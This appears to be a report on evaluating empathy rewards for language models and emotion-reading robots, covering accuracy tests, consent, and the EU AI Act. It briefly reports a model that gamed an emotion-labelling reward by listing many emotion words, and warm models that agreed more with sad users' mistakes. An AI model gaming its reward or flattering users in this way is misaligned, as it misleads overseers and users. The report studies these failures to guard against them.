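What someone needs can change within a few minutes. A woman may want comfort at first, then help to understand what happened, then advice about tomorrow. In September 2026, Huang and colleagues introduced a reward that tries to follow these changes. Before each reply, a language model writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria with weights for understanding the user, responding to their emotions and helping them move forward. Another model scores the reply against it. If the weights are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 and a reply scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, the reward is:

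0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.71

The rubric writer learned partly from 2,800 pairs of replies that human annotators had compared. As a result, it gave most weight to emotions early in a conversation, then to understanding from about the eighth turn. When Huang and colleagues retrained RLVER with this reward, it paraphrased less, gave less advice, and more often offered new ways of seeing the problem. With another training method, the model also asked more questions. In a blind comparison, 15 annotators with backgrounds related to psychology chose the new version 51.5% of the time and each of two older versions about 24% of the time.

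This is the best evidence here that an empathy reward can make a model more attentive to what a user needs, because people preferred the result without knowing which model had produced it. But the annotators were judging someone else's conversation and couldn't know what the user privately felt. The rubric scores also matched human preferences only moderately. On 166 new pairs of replies, the reply people preferred got the higher score in 59% of cases and the lower score in 29%.

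Huang and colleagues don't describe any gaming of the new reward, but they warn that it could make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive, and they recommend monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance. They checked that the training had largely preserved performance in mathematics, coding and instruction-following, as Wang and colleagues had done for RLVER. These checks may miss the most relevant side effect, because the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested agreed more with sad users' mistakes even though they did about as well as before on mathematics, and most did on broad knowledge too.

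### Rewarding the right inference

None of these rewards compares a stated guess about a user's feelings with the user's own report. Such a reward would have loopholes too. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model rewarded for naming emotions that matched the correct labels. It learned to list many emotion words, since each extra word was another chance of a match, so the researchers added penalties for long lists.

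A developer could cheaply train a model for empathic accuracy using simulated users. RLVER's software already stores each simulated user's hidden intention, so the model could write down one guess at it before replying and earn part of its reward for being right. The model would then learn to understand people as another language model imagines them, which may amount to stereotype accuracy. The developer would still have to test the model on real people who had reported what they felt.

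## Checking a robot while it is being tuned and used

A test on real people soon goes out of date if the team keeps changing the robot. A new prompt, a new voice or an update from the language model's supplier can each alter what the robot infers and how warm it seems. A short routine lets a team keep track of both:

1. Before any tuning, measure the robot's accuracy against users' own reports, its perceived warmth, and an outcome.
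2. Set aside one accuracy test and one outcome. Never use them as a reward or to choose between prototypes.
3. Decide how large a drop in accuracy will stop a release, and write it down.
4. Repeat all three measurements after every change, or every month if the robot learns while people use it.

Engineers can easily break the second step by accident. If they try ten prompts and keep the one that scores best on the reserved test, they have fitted the prompt to that test, and its score will probably be too high. They need separate material for everyday development, some of which can come from published datasets. In one task from the *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (2025), a model is given images and the history of a conversation in which the robot Jibo made a social or emotional error, then picks what Jibo should have done instead. This is a useful check on a robot's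 responses, but it doesn't test whether the model can tell what the person felt, so the team also needs recordings with the speakers' own reports of their feelings.

### Three versions of one robot

Suppose a company tunes the robot that coaches people through ten logic problems, and rewards it for high warmth ratings. The numbers here are invented. For each version, 150 new users rate the robot's warmth on RoSAS, and the software counts the problems they solve. Each version also estimates how frustrated people were in a set of 200 recordings, which is the same for every version. The accuracy score is the average correlation between these estimates and the recorded people's own reports of frustration, minus the correlation expected from guessing.

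| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived warmth (1–9) | 5.6 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Accuracy above guessing | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Problems solved | 60% | 61% | 52% |

If a dashboard showed only ratings, both releases would look successful. If it also showed the outcome, the company would see the harm at version 3, after it had released version 2 and built on it. Only the accuracy score shows a warning sign at version 2.

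The outcome could stay the same at first because the early errors don't matter much. Version 2 might miss mild frustration in people who would have solved the problem anyway. Version 3 might also assume that people who are stuck are doing fine, and so stay quiet when those people need a hint.

Adding time spent with the robot to the dashboard wouldn't necessarily help. *Responsible Personalisation* points out that a robot can weaken people's independence by anticipating their needs and sparing them effort, and that this tends to look like success on measures of engagement and efficiency. It recommends measuring independence and retained skills directly. For the coaching robot, the company could ask people to solve a few problems alone a week later.

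### How large a difference must be

When different people test each version, a difference between two averages has to exceed roughly this amount before it is more than noise:

1.96 × standard deviation × √(2 ÷ people per version)

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points for warmth and 25 percentage points for problems solved, the thresholds are 0.34 points and 5.7 percentage points. Both rises in warmth exceed the warmth threshold, and the fall of 8 percentage points in problems solved between versions 1 and 3 exceeds the threshold for that measure. With only 30 people per version, the threshold for problems solved would be 12.7 percentage points, and the company would probably have dismissed the fall as chance.

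The accuracy test is more precise because every version estimates the same recordings. The threshold is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the *change* in each recording's score, divided by the square root of the number of recordings. If that standard deviation is 0.25, the threshold is 0.035. Version 2's drop of 0.06 exceeds this, so it is clearly real, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.09.

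The table makes Version 2's outcome look more certain than it is. The interval for the change runs from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 6.7, so Version 2 may already have done some harm.

A sensible rule is to release a new version only if the team can show that accuracy has not fallen too far. If the limit is a drop of 0.05 from version 1, the whole confidence interval for the drop must lie below 0.05. This rule would have stopped version 2. Under the more obvious rule, which stops a release only if the drop is statistically significant, careless testing makes a worse version more likely to pass. With 20 recordings, the drop would have to exceed 0.11 to be significant, so version 2 would have passed.

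The limit should apply to the total drop since version 1. A team that allowed a drop of 0.05 at each release could lose 0.20 over four releases without breaking its rule. The team can choose the limit by using the two-by-two experiment to estimate how much benefit users lose when accuracy falls.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If a team tests 20 harmless changes on three measures, it should expect one or two significant drops by chance. Rerunning the test with new people or recordings will usually show whether a drop is real. Users also change with the seasons, so it is safer to randomly assign some of them to the old version while others try the new one.

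### Gathering accuracy data in use

Recordings can't show whether a robot judges its current users' feelings accurately, since people may talk differently to a warmer robot. The easiest way to check is for the robot to state its guess and invite a correction: "That sounds embarrassing. Have I got that right?" This takes a few seconds, and a user who says no also corrects the misunderstanding.

The answers are biased, though, because some users will agree out of politeness or adopt the robot's word for what they feel. Warmth could make this worse if people find it harder to contradict a kind robot. In the following invented example, users always confirm a correct guess but also accept some wrong ones.

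| | Older version | Warmer version |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses that are right | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong guesses that users accept | 50% | 70% |
| Guesses that users confirm | 60 + 20 = 80% | 50 + 35 = 85% |

The warmer robot is less accurate but gets more confirmations. To detect this, the robot can ask an open question such as "How did that feel?" on a random half of occasions and log its guess without saying it, so that the person can't agree with it out of politeness. If its guesses match people's answers much less often on those occasions than people confirm the guesses it says aloud, they are confirming too readily.

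The robot should also choose the moments at random. If it asks only when it is confident, the team will see its best guesses.

Silence is even harder to interpret than agreement. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025), a robot explained recipes and made scripted communication errors, while users pressed a button after each remark to report whether they had noticed one. The researchers tried to detect the errors from users' faces. They came to question when people intend to give a robot negative feedback, and whether the button made people less inclined to show it in other ways. A correction button may therefore change the reactions a team hopes to study.

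Occasional brief reports avoid the problem of suggestion. Once a week, at a random time, a tablet could ask the user to rate how pleasant her current feeling is and choose a word for it. In four weeks, 200 homes would provide up to 800 reports, equivalent to about 420 independent ones if reports from the same person correlate at 0.3. But people may ignore the tablet when they are upset. If the robot also tends to misread them at those times, its accuracy will look too high. The team should publish the response rate and check whether the robot's estimates differ between answered and unanswered requests.

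Checking the robot against face-reading software would save users effort, but the two could agree because both mistake concentration for unhappiness. *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* reports that its own software may have made this mistake.

### When to keep an accurate inference quiet

A robot doesn't have to say everything it infers, and an evaluator can score the inferences in its log whether or not it says them aloud. If the woman in the kitchen has described the meeting, "that sounds humiliating" responds to something she chose to share. If she has said nothing and the robot infers shame from her face, the same remark may feel like an intrusion. It is worse if her son has just walked in. *Responsible Personalisation* warns that bystanders can learn private things from how a robot treats someone, even without access to its data.

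The robot can often act on an inference about a user's feelings without stating it. For example, it could ask whether she wants to talk about her day, which lets her decline without having to deny a feeling. A reasonable default is for the robot to name a feeling only when the user has raised the subject, no one else is present, and saying it would help. Signs that someone is in danger need a separate procedure, agreed in advance with clinicians or carers.

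This is in tension with openness. The same paper recommends telling users what a robot infers as well as what it records, because they can't contest a conclusion they don't know about. A private record that users can open, correct and delete satisfies both concerns better than constant commentary.

### Recording people at home

Consent forms usually list the cameras and microphones but not what the robot will infer from them. *Responsible Personalisation* notes that researchers sometimes leave this information out to avoid influencing how people behave. A home robot may infer moods, health problems and strained relationships that nobody agreed to reveal. It also moves around, so visitors can't easily tell what it can see. The paper recommends a visible signal whenever a robot is recording, and settings that let people limit what it senses in different situations instead of accepting or refusing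 everything.

A team can reduce the risk by keeping less data. Once it has scored a conversation, it may need only the score, the robot's estimate and the user's report. It can then delete the video unless the user has agreed to its use in future tests.

Children and people with dementia need more protection, and it is harder to collect accurate reports from them. A parent or legal representative may be able to give permission, but the team should still stop if the child or person with dementia seems unwilling. Someone with dementia may not remember an earlier feeling, so asking a simple question at the time is better than reviewing a recording later. The team should treat a carer's answer as an onlooker's label, not as the person's own report. Access to the results also matters. For example, a daughter who sets up a robot for her mother shouldn't automatically receive a record of her mother's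 moods.

### What the EU's AI Act allows

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that this data includes faces, voices, gestures, typing rhythm and heartbeats. Detecting a smile doesn't count unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. Analysing written text doesn't count either, so a robot that works only from a transcript probably falls outside the definition, but one that also uses tone of voice falls inside it.

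The Act treats shame as an emotion and fatigue as a physical state. A robot is therefore recognising emotion if it infers from the face of the woman in the kitchen that she is ashamed, but not if it infers that she is exhausted.

The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Applying the guidelines' examples to robots that read faces or voices gives the following results:

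| Use | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A school's robot infers pupils' interest | Yes |
| A family's robot infers emotions while teaching a language at home | No, unless a school requires its use |
| An employer's robot looks for signs of burnout | Yes |
| A shop's robot infers customers' emotions | No, but it must not track the staff |
| A care robot infers patients' emotions | No, but the operator must take steps to avoid screening staff |

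The exceptions are narrow. The therapeutic exception covers certified medical devices, but not checks on general wellbeing. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, such as detecting stress that would endanger someone who handles hazardous chemicals. Helping a student or employee with autism can qualify as a medical reason. A school can still use a robot tutor that adapts to right and wrong answers, because it doesn't need to infer emotion.

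The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept that date. Outside workplaces and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, and the amendment postponed the main duties for such systems to 2 December 2027. Robots already on the market by then generally come under these duties only if their design later changes significantly, so a team that keeps tuning its robot will need to watch for such changes.

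According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a companion that works through language is not automatically high-risk, but it may be if it infers emotions from voice or video. The draft counts a smartwatch that monitors its owner's mood as high-risk, even if nobody else sees the results. A home robot that monitors mood from its owner's face would presumably count too.

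Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it, including when they analyse recordings afterwards. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty doesn't cover personal use, so a family may not have to warn its visitors under this rule. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out in *EU AI Act update* that giving notice doesn't make a banned use lawful and that data protection law still applies.

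### Overtrust and the choice of a warmer robot

*Responsible Personalisation* also makes recommendations about people who trust a robot too much or spend too much time with it. Developers should explain the robot's limits, avoid making it overly agreeable, and restrict emotional appeals unless the user or someone responsible for the user explicitly allows them. The robot should sometimes try a different approach or ask whether an old assumption still holds. For autistic children, who may find surprises stressful, it should introduce changes gradually.

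This is sensible advice, but the paper doesn't test it or say which signs reliably reveal overtrust. Users' corrections are one possible measure. If people accept wrong guesses almost as often as right ones, they either trust the robot too much or are too polite to object. Overengagement is harder to judge from hours of use. The paper mentions a care-home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal. Staff would easily notice that dependence, but it would not be obvious from a usage log.

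A company can still offer a warmer robot, because some people want a gentle voice and plenty of encouragement, and their enjoyment matters. *Responsible Personalisation* distinguishes settings that users choose from behaviour that a robot learns by itself, and a chosen setting is easier to understand and reverse. Overriding people's preferences for their own good can be patronising, as can giving every older person an affectionate companion, which some find undignified.

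Users can feel a robot's warmth but can't see any loss of accuracy. A fair compromise is to offer several levels of warmth, require each to pass the same accuracy and outcome checks, and describe any remaining difference in plain words. The company should also be wary of making the most popular level the default because, as in the selection model, that would favour whatever people rate highly, even for users who never chose it.
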